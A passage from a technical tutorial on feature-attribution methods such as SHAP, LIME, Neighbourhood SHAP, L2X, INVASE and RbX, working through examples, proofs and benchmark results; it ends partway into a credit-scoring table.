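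SHAP does better on (b). Changing either feature alone leaves the prediction unchanged, but SHAP sometimes replaces both at once. A quarter of the background has neither feature positive, so v(∅) is ¾. Once either feature is known, v is 1, so each feature scores ½ · (1 − ¾) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ⅛.

The score depends on the background as well as the applicant. In the bank example, each score is half the share of background customers who have neither high debts nor a short credit history. If only 1% of them have neither problem, each score falls to 0.005. If the bank refused everyone in the background, every value of v is 1, so both reasons for the applicant's refusal score zero.

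In (c), SHAP gives the switch x6 the highest score, whereas LIME finds it only with a medium kernel. But SHAP also gives x3 and x4 nonzero scores, although the formula that applies at the target does not contain them. This happens because SHAP averages over the orders in which features become known. In half of these orders, x6 comes before x1, so the first formula certainly applies and adding x1 changes v by x1. In the other half, x6 is still unknown, each formula has a probability of ½, and adding x1 changes v by only x1/2. The average is ¾ · x1. Adding x3 changes v by zero if x6 is already known and by x3/2 if it is not, so the average is ¼ · x3.

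An inactive feature therefore outranks an active one whenever its value is more than three times as large. For example, if x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.8, the active x1 scores 0.15 and the inactive x3 scores 0.2. If we draw targets at random from the background and leave x6 out of the ranking, active features take both of the top places 61% of the time and fill 80% of those places on average. SHAP's ranking on this function is much better than chance, but far from reliable.

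The choice of baseline can remove the problem or make it worse. With x6 = 0.5 in the baseline, active and inactive features of equal size get equal credit, as the table shows. If x6 is negative in the baseline, no combination of target and baseline values uses the second formula, so x3 and x4 score zero, but x6 does too.

### Credit from other regimes

Amoukou and Brunel generalise this result. Their Theorem 2.1 covers models that divide the inputs into box-shaped regions and apply a separate linear formula in each, provided the features are independent. In simplified notation, the score of feature l is

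φl = Σ [ Blk + alk · (xl − mlk) · Wlk ]

where the sum runs over all the regions k. The coefficient alk is the feature's weight in region k, and mlk is the feature's average value within that region. The factor Wlk measures how often the mixed inputs fall into region k as the target's values replace the background's, averaged over all orders. The term Blk accounts for the feature's role in deciding which region applies, and it vanishes if the borders of region k do not restrict feature l.

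In function (c), Wlk is ¾ for x1 in the region that applies and ¼ for x3 in the region that does not. The sum includes every region the mixed inputs can reach, so the explanation includes coefficients from regions that do not apply.

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can assign importance to a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant". This does not contradict the dummy axiom, because a feature they call globally irrelevant may still be used by the model. They call a feature globally important if it helps define the border of some region, so x3 counts as globally irrelevant even though the model uses it whenever x6 is positive. A feature the model never uses, such as x5, has a coefficient of zero in every region and restricts no border, so both terms of the formula, and therefore its score, are zero everywhere. The theorem shows that SHAP can credit a feature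 in one regime for its effect in another.

Whether the leak is an error depends on what counts as local. Of the four definitions of relevance, only neighbourhood dependence counts x3 and x4 as relevant at the target in (c), and only if the radius is large enough. SHAP with a marginal average effectively uses the whole background as its neighbourhood. To address the leak, Amoukou and Brunel compute importance separately within regions where the model behaves similarly.

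They also suggest that the theorem matters for neural networks with piecewise linear activations, which likewise apply a different linear formula in each region. Mixing target and background values can still move an input from one region to another, so the same mechanism applies, but the exact formula does not because the regions generally have slanted borders and are not boxes.

### A feature that decides the prediction but scores zero

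Huang and Marques-Silva have pressed a more basic objection since 2023. They compare exact Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets and show that a feature in such a set can score zero while a feature in none of them gets a nonzero score. One of the smallest examples is in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. It is a classifier with two features, each 0 or 1, and three numbered classes:

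| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Holding x1 at 1 guarantees that output whatever x2 is, so {x1} is sufficient. Holding x2 at 1 does not guarantee it, because the output becomes 3 if x1 changes to 0. Therefore, {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set.

With all four inputs equally likely, the value function is easy to compute:

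- v(∅) = (−5 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0
- v({1}) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1
- v({2}) = (3 + 1)/2 = 2
- v({1, 2}) = 1

The scores follow:

φ1 = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 2) = 0

φ2 = ½ · (2 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1

Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 1, and learning it after x2 lowers it by 1. The two effects cancel, so x1 scores zero and x2 receives all the credit. The model uses x2 when x1 is 0, so the dummy axiom again holds.

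The same failure appears if we test relevance by changing one feature at a time instead of using sufficient sets. Changing x1 alone moves the output from 1 to 3, while changing x2 alone has no effect, so this test also selects only x1.

The outputs in this example were chosen to give x1 a score of exactly zero, but a score near zero would mislead in the same way. If the output at (0, 0) were −4.9 instead of −5, x1 would score −0.0125 and x2 would score 0.9875. A reader would still conclude that x2 decided the prediction.

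### How common the mismatches are

*Explainability is NOT a Game* examines all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output. For 11.9% of them, a feature in some minimal sufficient set scores zero for at least one target. For 99.67%, a feature in no minimal sufficient set gets a nonzero score for at least one target.

The percentages overstate how common misses are, because a function is counted if a miss occurs for even one of its 16 possible targets. The analysis records 43,008 misses of this kind among 1,048,544 combinations of function and target, so at most 4.1% of combinations are affected. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set has the largest score in at most 0.2% of combinations.

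The paper works through one of those rare cases. In it, a small decision tree outputs 0 for a target whose four features are all 0. The only minimal sufficient set contains features 2, 3 and 4, which each score −0.120, while feature 1 scores 0.172. The paper argues that feature 1 plays no part in fixing or changing the output, so its positive score should not be read as a push against the prediction.

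Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so counts over all of them are weak evidence about trained models. The later papers show that the mismatches also occur beyond tiny examples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with such mismatches exist for any number of features above two or three. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes.

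### Continuous models

A remaining objection was that these classifiers jump abruptly between class numbers, and that averaging class numbers is itself artificial. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct models with continuous outputs that are also Lipschitz-continuous, meaning the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers often seek this property because it limits how much a small disturbance can change a prediction.

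One of their models has two features between 0 and 2, with the target at (1, 1). With one choice of its adjustable constant, the function can be written as follows:

- x1, if both features are at most 1
- 2x1 − 1, if x1 is at least 1 and x2 is at most 1
- x1 + 7(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), if x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 1
- 2x1 − 1 − (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), if both features are at least 1

The formulas agree wherever the regions meet, so there are no jumps. When x1 is 1, the output is 1 for every value of x2. Averaging over evenly spread inputs gives v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1, 2}) = 1. The scores are therefore

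φ1 = ½ · (1 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ2 = ½ · (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25

The zero for x1 is a more serious error than the credit for x2. The credit is defensible under neighbourhood dependence, because x2 affects the output once x1 moves slightly away from 1 and x2 is above 1. The zero is wrong even by that standard, because even the smallest change to x1 changes the output, which rises with x1 at a slope of 1 on one side of the target and 2 on the other.

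This function still has kinks where its pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues outline how to make it as smooth as desired without changing the scores, by replacing the function in a thin strip around each kink with polynomials that keep the same averages. SHAP can therefore give zero to a feature that matters even when the model is smooth, although the construction does not show how often this happens in models trained on data.

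### Does a zero mean no influence?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was designed to divide the difference between one output and an average output among the features, not to test whether a feature belongs to a sufficient set. In the two-feature classifier, the output exceeds the average by 1, and x1's score of 0 is correct because its contributions to that difference average out to zero. The score of 1 for x2 also makes sense, because inputs with x2 = 1 avoid the output of −5 that lowers the average.

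Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They acknowledge that a disagreement between two measures of importance need not be a serious problem, and offer a test based on adversarial examples rather than explanations. An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the prediction. By the duality described earlier, the features that appear in minimal adversarial examples are exactly those in minimal sufficient sets. In the two-feature classifier, changing the prediction requires changing x1 but not x2.

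The reply successfully defends the arithmetic, with the concession that a feature can score zero and still have influence. *Explainability is NOT a Game* quotes a stronger claim from 2010 work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who held that the Shapley properties ensure that any effect of a feature on the output shows up in its score. The two-feature classifier is a counterexample. Adding x1 changes v by +1 in one order and −1 in the other, and these changes cancel in the average. An explanation that reported their range as well as their average would show that x1 matters.

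The two camps also disagree about where the fault lies. Amoukou and Brunel see no strong justification for averaging over all sets of features, because some sets predict the output poorly and only add noise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* similarly suggests that some sets should not count, and calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". By 2024, the same critics had moved to the milder view that the Shapley formula is sound and the value function is at fault.

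### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a value function that equals 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's resulting score is zero exactly when the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

Fixing one more feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so adding a feature changes v by either 0 or 1, and there are no negative changes to cancel the positive ones. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, adding it last to that set changes v from 0 to 1, so its score is positive. If it belongs to none, any sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it, so adding it never changes v and its score is zero.

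In the two-feature classifier, the new scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. On the three small functions, with the tolerance still at 0.5, x1 and x2 each score ½ in both (a) and (b). In (c), x1, x2 and x6 each score ⅓ and the other three features score zero. This version finds every feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient set, including the two in (a) that ordinary SHAP misses.

The new score shows how often a feature completes a sufficient set, but no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. It is also much harder to compute. For certain logical circuits that allow fast exact computation of ordinary SHAP scores, Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) presents Shapley scores built on a similar principle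 as promising replacements for SHAP, but notes that they can't avoid this difficulty. Even for very simple classes of classifier, deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal sufficient set is NP-hard, so a score that is zero exactly when a feature belongs to none must also be hard to compute.

A compromise that needs less computation uses the probability that the prediction stays the same when the known features are fixed. SHAP software can estimate this by explaining a modified model that outputs 1 if the prediction matches the one for the input being explained and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. Standard SHAP produced 43 mismatches, in which a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set outscored one that belongs to such a set, and the modified version produced none. This result doesn't guarantee that the modified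 version will always avoid mismatches, because the modified model is a yes-or-no classifier, and earlier work had found mismatches in such classifiers.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) makes the sufficiency score practical for larger models by checking sufficiency against a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the target on those features gets the same prediction as the target. The program, nuSHAP, then estimates the Shapley values by adding features in many random orders.

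Using a sample weakens the guarantee. An influential feature can score zero if no sampled input reveals its influence, and an unused feature can receive credit. For example, suppose a model outputs x1, and x2 equals x1 in every sampled input. Fixing x2 then excludes every sampled input with a different output, so {x2} appears sufficient and the two features score ½ each. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model.

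The standard software and nuSHAP received the same samples for 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and for 20 images of handwritten digits. Their rankings of the top five features showed essentially no correlation, which demonstrates that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice. The comparison doesn't establish which ranking was better, because the two programs measure different things and the features that mattered to these models were unknown.

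### Making the background local

Another way to change the value function is to keep the average output but draw the stand-in values from inputs close to the target. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call this Neighbourhood SHAP. It weights each background record by its closeness to the target on the unknown features:

v(S) = Σ wi · f(xS, zi) / Σ wi, where wi = exp(−Di² / σ²)

Here zi contains record i's values for the unknown features, Di is the record's distance from the target on those features, and σ is a bandwidth that the user chooses. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP, while every score approaches zero as σ shrinks. Changing σ changes only the weights, so trying several bandwidths requires no further queries to the model.

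Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Neighbourhood SHAP with a model that outputs 2x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 fixed at 2, x1 affects the output only through its sign. SHAP and LIME give x1 a score of the same size however far it is from zero, whereas its Neighbourhood SHAP score shrinks as x1 moves away from zero.

In an example with trained models, ordinary SHAP and Neighbourhood SHAP are used to explain a prediction of daily bike rentals on an unusually hot day. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive score, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gives it a negative one. Both scores seem right, but for different comparisons, because temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 across all days and −0.08 among days about as hot as this one.

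A local background can also help reveal an influential feature that a developer has tried to hide. A developer can build a model that predicts reoffending from race alone when an input looks realistic, and from an unrelated column when the input looks like one of SHAP's artificial mixtures. KernelSHAP then credits the unrelated column and understates the role of race. Neighbourhood SHAP creates fewer unrealistic mixtures because it combines similar people. In a test on ten individuals, the unrelated column did not affect Neighbourhood SHAP's scores, and race received a larger share of the credit than under KernelSHAP.

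On function (c), a local background greatly reduces the credit that features get from the inactive formula. With the same evenly spread background as before and σ = 0.5, the scores of x3 and x4 shrink from −0.125 to about −0.002. The switch x6 still scores 0.16, but x1 and x2 fall from 0.375 to 0.05. With σ = 0.1, all six scores are practically zero.

The active features score zero because Neighbourhood SHAP compares the target with its neighbours. In a linear model with independent features, feature i scores ai(xi − mi), where ai is the feature's slope, xi is its value in the target, and mi is its weighted average among nearby records. If the data are spread evenly around the target, mi equals xi and the feature scores zero even though its slope is nonzero. A narrow bandwidth can therefore hide features that the gradient would find. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing the scores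 by their total to compare bandwidths, but this cannot recover a feature whose score is exactly zero.

Weighting by neighbourhood doesn't improve the scores for the other two functions either. In (a), both scores remain zero at every bandwidth because the positive and negative products still cancel. In (b), setting σ to 0.5 reduces each score from 0.125 to about 0.00001, since almost none of the weight falls on records where both features are negative. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths instead of relying on one. For (b), such a plot would show the two influential features scoring near zero unless the neighbourhood is wide.

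## How do benchmarks with planted features test recovery?

Several of the comparisons so far could not show which ranking was right, because nobody knew which features mattered to the models. Benchmarks with planted features avoid this problem. The tester draws inputs from a known distribution, labels them with a rule that uses only some of the features (the planted ones), and obtains a model of the rule, usually by training it on the labelled data. The tester then runs an attribution method on many target points and checks whether it ranks the planted features highest.

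*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed four such rules to test its method, L2X, and several later papers reuse or adapt them.

### The four rules

Each input has ten independent features drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last rule, x1 is instead drawn with equal probability from a normal distribution centred at 3 or one centred at −3. Each rule computes a number s, and the label is 1 with probability e^s/(1 + e^s). This probability is ½ when s is 0, and approaches 1 as s increases and 0 as s decreases. Some later papers swap the two labels, which doesn't change which features matter.

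| Rule | Value of s | Planted features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | x1·x2 | x1, x2 |
| Orange skin | x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² − 4 | x1 to x4 |
| Nonlinear additive | −100·sin(2x1) + 2·abs(x2) + x3 + exp(−x4) | x1 to x4 |
| Feature switching | orange skin on x2 to x5 if x1 comes from the curve at 3; otherwise nonlinear additive on x6 to x9 | x1 and the four in use |

XOR is hard because neither feature alone gives any information about the label. If x1 is 2 and x2 is unknown, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a method has to consider both features together.

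In the orange skin dataset, one label is more common near the centre and the other surrounds it like a peel. Large positive and large negative values have the same effect, so a straight line fitted to the whole dataset shows no trend. The slope of s for each planted feature is twice the feature's value, so when that value is close to zero, the slope is too, and the feature is easy to confuse with noise.

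In the nonlinear additive rule, the sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms together average about 3. For about 96% of inputs, the probability of label 1 is below 0.1% or above 99.9%, and small changes to the input barely change the model's prediction.

Of the four rules, only feature switching has relevant features that differ between inputs. The switch, x1, has the same role as x6 in function (c), and its slope is close to zero at most targets. When x1 is 3, the probability that it came from the other curve is about one in 66 million, so changing x1 slightly has almost no effect. Chen and colleagues still count the switch as relevant for every input, but Amoukou and Brunel left it out of their scoring.

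### L2X and its test

L2X trains two neural networks together. The first, the selector, reads an input and picks k of its features. The second predicts the model's output from those k features alone, with the rest set to zero. Training both networks to make this prediction accurate approximately maximises the mutual information between the chosen features and the output, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. Once trained, the selector can rank a new input's features in a single pass, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of queries for each input.

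For each rule, Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and explained its predictions on 10,000 validation inputs. They set k to the number of planted features and recorded the median rank of those features for each input. They compared L2X with LIME, KernelSHAP and three methods that use the network's internals: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers.

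L2X did best on the nonlinear additive and switching rules. L2X, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT did best on XOR. All the methods were close to perfect on orange skin, where L2X and LIME gave the most stable results. The comparison dates from 2018, so it doesn't include RbX or the newer versions of SHAP described above.

L2X also had an advantage on the first three rules, where the same features are relevant for every input. Its selector is trained on the whole dataset, so it can learn one ranking and reuse it, while LIME and KernelSHAP compute each input's explanation separately.

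### How the scores work

Suppose the planted features are x1 to x4, and a method ranks the ten features in the order x2, x1, x7, x4, x9, x3, followed by the other four. If we take the top four as its answer, it has found three planted features and one false positive, x7.

Recall here is the share of planted features found, which some papers call the true-positive rate. The false discovery rate, the share of reported features that are not planted, is 100% minus the precision. All three measures depend on k, the number of features reported:

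| k | Planted features found | Recall | Precision | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 67% | 33% |

The median rank does not depend on k. The planted features in this example rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th, so their median rank is 3. A perfect ranking would give a median of 2.5, and random rankings would give 5.5 on average.

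However, the median rank doesn't depend on how low the worst-placed features rank. If x3 came last instead of sixth, the median would still be 3. On the switching rule, a method that ranked the four active features first and the switch last would have a median rank of 3, the same as a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues' test therefore can't show whether any of the methods found the switch.

### Choosing k and allowing for chance

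When k equals the number of planted features, recall and precision are equal, because each planted feature missing from the top k is replaced by one that wasn't planted. Reporting both then gives no more information than reporting one.

Setting k this way also gives the method a number that no real user has. A bank's customer, for example, does not know whether two features or five influenced the decision. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) continues the practice by giving L2X a separate k for each dataset, but oddly uses k = 1 for an XOR dataset with two relevant features, so L2X could recover at most half of them.

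Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used a more realistic procedure that a user could also follow. They tried every k from 1 to 7 and kept the value that gave the most accurate predictions.

Lemhadri and colleagues supply the true number of planted features but never let a method select a feature that it scored zero. This rule prevents a method from finding planted features by luck among those it scored zero. If four features are planted and a method gives nonzero scores to only three features, all of them planted, its recall is 75% and its precision is 100%.

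A method can recover some planted features by luck because these benchmarks have few features. If it picks k of d features at random, each planted feature has a k/d chance of being picked, so the expected recall is k/d. With ten features and the true k, that is 20% on XOR, 40% on orange skin and nonlinear additive, and 50% on switching. A recall of 60% is well above chance on XOR but only slightly above it on switching. Adding irrelevant features makes the test more demanding. With 100 features, the expected recall from random picking falls to 2% on XOR and 5% on switching.

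### A trained network or a written model

The tester knows which features the rule uses, but attribution methods explain the trained network, which may use different ones. If the network does not use a planted feature, a faithful explanation will omit it and score lower. The score may also drop if the network has fit noise in an irrelevant feature, because a faithful explanation may include that feature.

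Chen and colleagues thought it safe to assume from the networks' error rates that they had learned the planted features and ignored the others. The error rate doesn't justify that assumption for the nonlinear additive rule. The sine term is so large that a model could use only x1, ignore the other three planted features, and still predict the same label as the full rule on more than 99% of inputs.

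Lemhadri and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the network with two models that can use only the planted features, so any credit given to another feature must be a false alarm. One model computes the rule's probability formula. The other is a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the outcomes of the five training points most similar on the planted features alone.

Even in a written model, a planted feature may not matter at every target. Under the nonlinear additive rule with x1 = 0.5, the sine term is about −84, so as long as x1 is fixed, no realistic values of x2, x3 and x4 would noticeably change the prediction. In practice, no feature passes the gradient test because the model is so flat at this target, and only x1 passes the single-change test or belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The other three features count only under neighbourhood dependence, and only if the neighbourhood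 is wide enough to include values of x1 where the sine term is close to zero.

The benchmark still counts all four as relevant at every target, so a method that correctly reported only x1 as affecting this prediction would get a recall of 25%. High recall on this rule shows that a method finds features the model uses somewhere, which is a weaker result than finding those that influence a particular prediction.

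### A mistake in the switching labels

Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about which features are relevant under the switching rule. They first state that x2 to x5 determine the label when x1 comes from the curve centred at 3. A few lines later, they list the true features as x1 to x5 when x1 comes from the curve centred at −3, and as x1 and x6 to x9 otherwise. The second statement wrongly swaps the two cases.

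Lemhadri and colleagues repeat the reversal in their version, where x10 is the switch. Their formula uses x1 to x4 when x10 is near 3, but they describe features 5 to 9 as relevant when x10 is zero or positive, and features 1 to 4 and feature 9 as relevant otherwise. They also list feature 9 in place of feature 10, although their formula never uses x9.

If the mistake carried over into the scoring, even a perfect method would score poorly. With the labels in Chen and colleagues' text, it would match only the switch, for a recall of 20%, and its median rank would be 7 or 8, which is worse than random. With the labels in Lemhadri and colleagues' text, its recall would be zero.

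The wording alone does not show whether either set of published results was affected. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who reuses the benchmark should take the labels from the generating rule rather than the description.

### INVASE and its six datasets

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed the need to fix k. Its selector network can keep a different number of features for each input, and the training loss adds a penalty, λ, for each feature kept. The user still has to choose λ, and a large value can make the selector keep no features.

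Their benchmark has six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, with eleven independent features. Syn1 uses XOR on x1 and x2, Syn2 uses orange skin on x3 to x6, and Syn3 uses a milder nonlinear additive rule on x7 to x10, with the sine term multiplied by 10 instead of 100. Syn4 to Syn6 each switch between two of these rules according to the sign of x11.

*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) reproduces the INVASE paper's results. Each cell below gives the recall and then the false discovery rate, as percentages.

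| Dataset | Relevant features | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1: XOR | 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 |
| Syn2: orange skin | 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3: additive | 4 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
| Syn4: XOR or orange skin | 3 or 5 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 |
| Syn5: XOR or additive | 3 or 5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 |
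| Syn6: orange skin or additive | 5 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 |

L2X came last of the four on the additive rule, although it had been the best method on an additive rule in its own paper. The two tests used different rules and measures, and different people ran them, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they show that a method's rank can depend on details of the test.

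LIME's score on XOR is below the 18.2% expected from random picking. Its default binning would explain a failure there, because the model's average output is ½ whichever bin x1 falls into, which leaves LIME almost nothing to detect. Orange skin doesn't have this problem, because values in the outer bins have larger squares than values in the inner ones.

SHAP's misses on XOR, where its recall was 60.4%, must come from the trained model or from errors in estimating the scores, not from the Shapley formula. If we apply exact SHAP with a marginal average to the rule itself, x1 and x2 each score ½ · (p − ½), where p is the rule's output at the target, and every other feature scores zero. Recall would then be 100% unless x1 or x2 were exactly zero.

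The same uncertainty affects the larger version of the test, which adds 89 irrelevant features. On XOR, SHAP's recall falls to 4.4% and L2X's to 6.1%, while INVASE stays at 100%. SHAP may have failed to find the two features, or the model it was explaining may never have learned to use them.

Random picking is too weak a baseline for the switching datasets, because a single ranking used for all inputs can beat it. On Syn6, reporting x11 and any fixed four of the eight other relevant features for every input gives an average recall of 60%. A tree-based method that ranks features once for the whole dataset also scored 60%. LIME scored 50.5%, so its local explanations found fewer of the relevant features than one good global list. SHAP beat the list by only 11 percentage points.

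INVASE's scores also vary between implementations. Sun and Wang (2022) reimplemented it in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*. With eleven features, their version's recall was similar to that originally reported, but with 100 features, its recall on Syn4 was 27.0% rather than 66.3%.

### Why a good average can hide a missing switch

Average recall can be high even if a method misses the same feature every time. If five features are relevant and a method always finds the four in the active formula but never the switch, its recall is 80%.

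Jethani and colleagues measured how often each method selected the switch on three datasets similar to Syn4 to Syn6. L2X selected it for 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs, and INVASE for 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%. Overall recall was between 78% and 87% for both methods on all three datasets.

The omission results from how these methods are trained. The selector receives the whole input, including the switch, and can keep x1 and x2 when one formula applies and x3 to x6 when the other does. The second network can then infer the formula from the set of features it receives, so it doesn't need the value of the switch. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution leaves the switch out when each formula uses a different set of features and each selected feature adds a penalty. They attribute the cases where INVASE did select the switch to incomplete training. L2X has no such penalty and can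 include the switch when k is large enough.

In their medical example, a patient with chest pain is tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level might make heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more informative. An explanation that listed only the imaging findings would omit the test result that made them relevant.

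The selector can even pass on the prediction through its choice of features. In a test on handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel of each image. A separate network, trained on random subsets of pixels, identified 11.4% of the digits from the same selections, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random subsets of features, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector's choices. REAL-X selected the switch for every input in all three datasets, and its overall recall was between 93.5% and 98.4%. It also raised more false alarms than INVASE. On the dataset that switches between XOR and orange skin, REAL-X's false discovery rate was 10.7%, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

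## How does RbX search for features that other methods miss?

LIME and Neighbourhood SHAP define "near" by distance between inputs, so the kernel width or bandwidth often determines which features they find. RbX (region-based explanations) defines it by the model's output instead. The user specifies which predictions count as close to the one being explained, and RbX finds where the model's predictions leave that range. Lemhadri and colleagues give the example of a prediction of 13, for which the user might count anything between 10 and 20 as close. For a healthy patient, the range could be all the values doctors accept as healthy. For a yes-or-no decision, it could be every prediction on the same side of the threshold.

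According to the RbX paper, choosing how close two predictions must be to count as practically the same is simpler than picking a baseline, especially when features interact. A loan officer may know that default risks of 4% and 5% are practically the same, but not know how large a simultaneous change in age, income and debt can be and still count as small.

### The algorithm

The user chooses two tolerances, εL and εH. The closeness region E contains every input x for which

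f(x0) − εL ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x0) + εH

where x0 is the target point. RbX approximates E with a polytope, a shape with flat sides. It needs query access and a set of context points, which are representative inputs such as training records. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation across the context points.
2. Query the model at every context point and keep only the points with far predictions.
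3. Pull each of these points along a straight line towards the target until it reaches the edge of the closeness region.
4. Take the edge point nearest to the target and estimate the model's gradient there.
5. Make a flat cut through that point, at right angles to the gradient, and keep the side that contains the target. This side is called a halfspace.
6. Discard every edge point on or beyond the cut.
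7. Repeat from step 4 until no edge points remain or the number of cuts reaches a limit.

Step 3 uses bisection. The algorithm checks the midpoint of the line, keeps the half whose ends lie on opposite sides of the edge, and repeats. Ten rounds locate the edge to within a thousandth of the line's length.

The gradient in step 4 comes from finite differences. For feature i, the estimate is

gi = [f(v + δei) − f(v − δei)] / 2δ

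where ei is a step of one unit in that feature alone. Lemhadri and colleagues set δ to 0.1 standard deviations. They average the estimate over ten copies v of the edge point, each moved slightly at random, because the output of a model such as a decision tree jumps at the edge.

RbX's published pseudocode always keeps the side where the output is lower. This is correct where predictions become too high, but where they become too low it would cut off the target itself, so an implementation has to reverse the inequality there.

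A feature's escape distance is how far that feature alone must move from the target, up or down, to leave the finished polytope. The shorter the distance, the more important the feature. Distances are easier to read in each feature's own units, but expressing them in standard deviations allows the features to be ranked.

If the model never uses a feature, f(v + δei) and f(v − δei) are always equal, so that feature's gradient estimate is exactly zero. Every side of the polytope then runs parallel to the feature's axis, so moving along that axis never crosses a side. The escape distance is therefore infinite, and RbX gives the feature no importance, which satisfies sparsity exactly. Lemhadri and colleagues point out that a smoothed gradient estimate, or a curved shape such as an ellipsoid, would not give this guarantee.

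The number of queries is roughly

n + F·B + 2·d·m·K

for n context points, F of them with far predictions, B rounds of bisection, d features, m jittered copies and K cuts. In the credit example below, n is 1,751, d is 23, m is 10 and K is 6, and the tree places 569 of the context points on the far side. The paper doesn't give B, but 10 to 20 rounds would bring the total to between about 10,000 and 16,000 queries, two to three times LIME's default of 5,000. The predictions at the context points can be reused for other targets, but the bisection has to be repeated for each one.

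### The product of two features

Lemhadri and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with function (a), the product x1·x2 at (0, 0), with a tolerance of 0.5 and 500 context points drawn from a bell curve. The edge of the closeness region is four curves, one in each quadrant, where the product is 0.5 or −0.5. The points on these curves nearest to (0, 0) are about 0.71 from zero on both features.

At (0.71, 0.71), the gradient is also (0.71, 0.71), so the cut is the line x1 + x2 = 1.41. The curve in that quadrant lies on or beyond this line, so one cut removes all the quadrant's edge points. Each of the other three quadrants also needs one cut, and the four lines form a diamond with corners 1.41 from the centre. Both features therefore have an escape distance of about 1.41, although their gradients, their tabular LIME coefficients and their SHAP scores with a marginal average are zero.

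The tolerance affects the distances but not whether RbX finds the features. With a tolerance of ε, the corners are 2√ε from the centre, so a tolerance of 0.005 would give escape distances of about 0.14.

However, moving a feature by its escape distance may not change the prediction. At (1.41, 0), the output is still 0 because x2 is 0. The true closeness region extends forever along both axes, but the diamond cuts off these arms because a polytope built by successive cuts is always convex (it has no dents). Leaving the diamond along one axis shows that the output is sensitive to that feature in combination with others. To leave the closeness region itself, the user would have to change both features.

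### An applicant for credit

The earlier credit-scoring example uses data with 23 predictors from the company FICO. Lemhadri and colleagues fitted the decision tree, which has a depth of 3, to 1,751 of the 2,502 records. It misclassifies about 30% of the remaining records, compared with 26% for the best published model. The applicant's predicted probability of a good rating is 0.19, and the closeness region contains every input with a predicted probability below 0.5.

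The table gives scores for the six features the paper lists. The two SHAP columns use different baselines, both from the same leaf of the tree.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Escape distance | LIME | SHAP, baseline 1 | SHAP, baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
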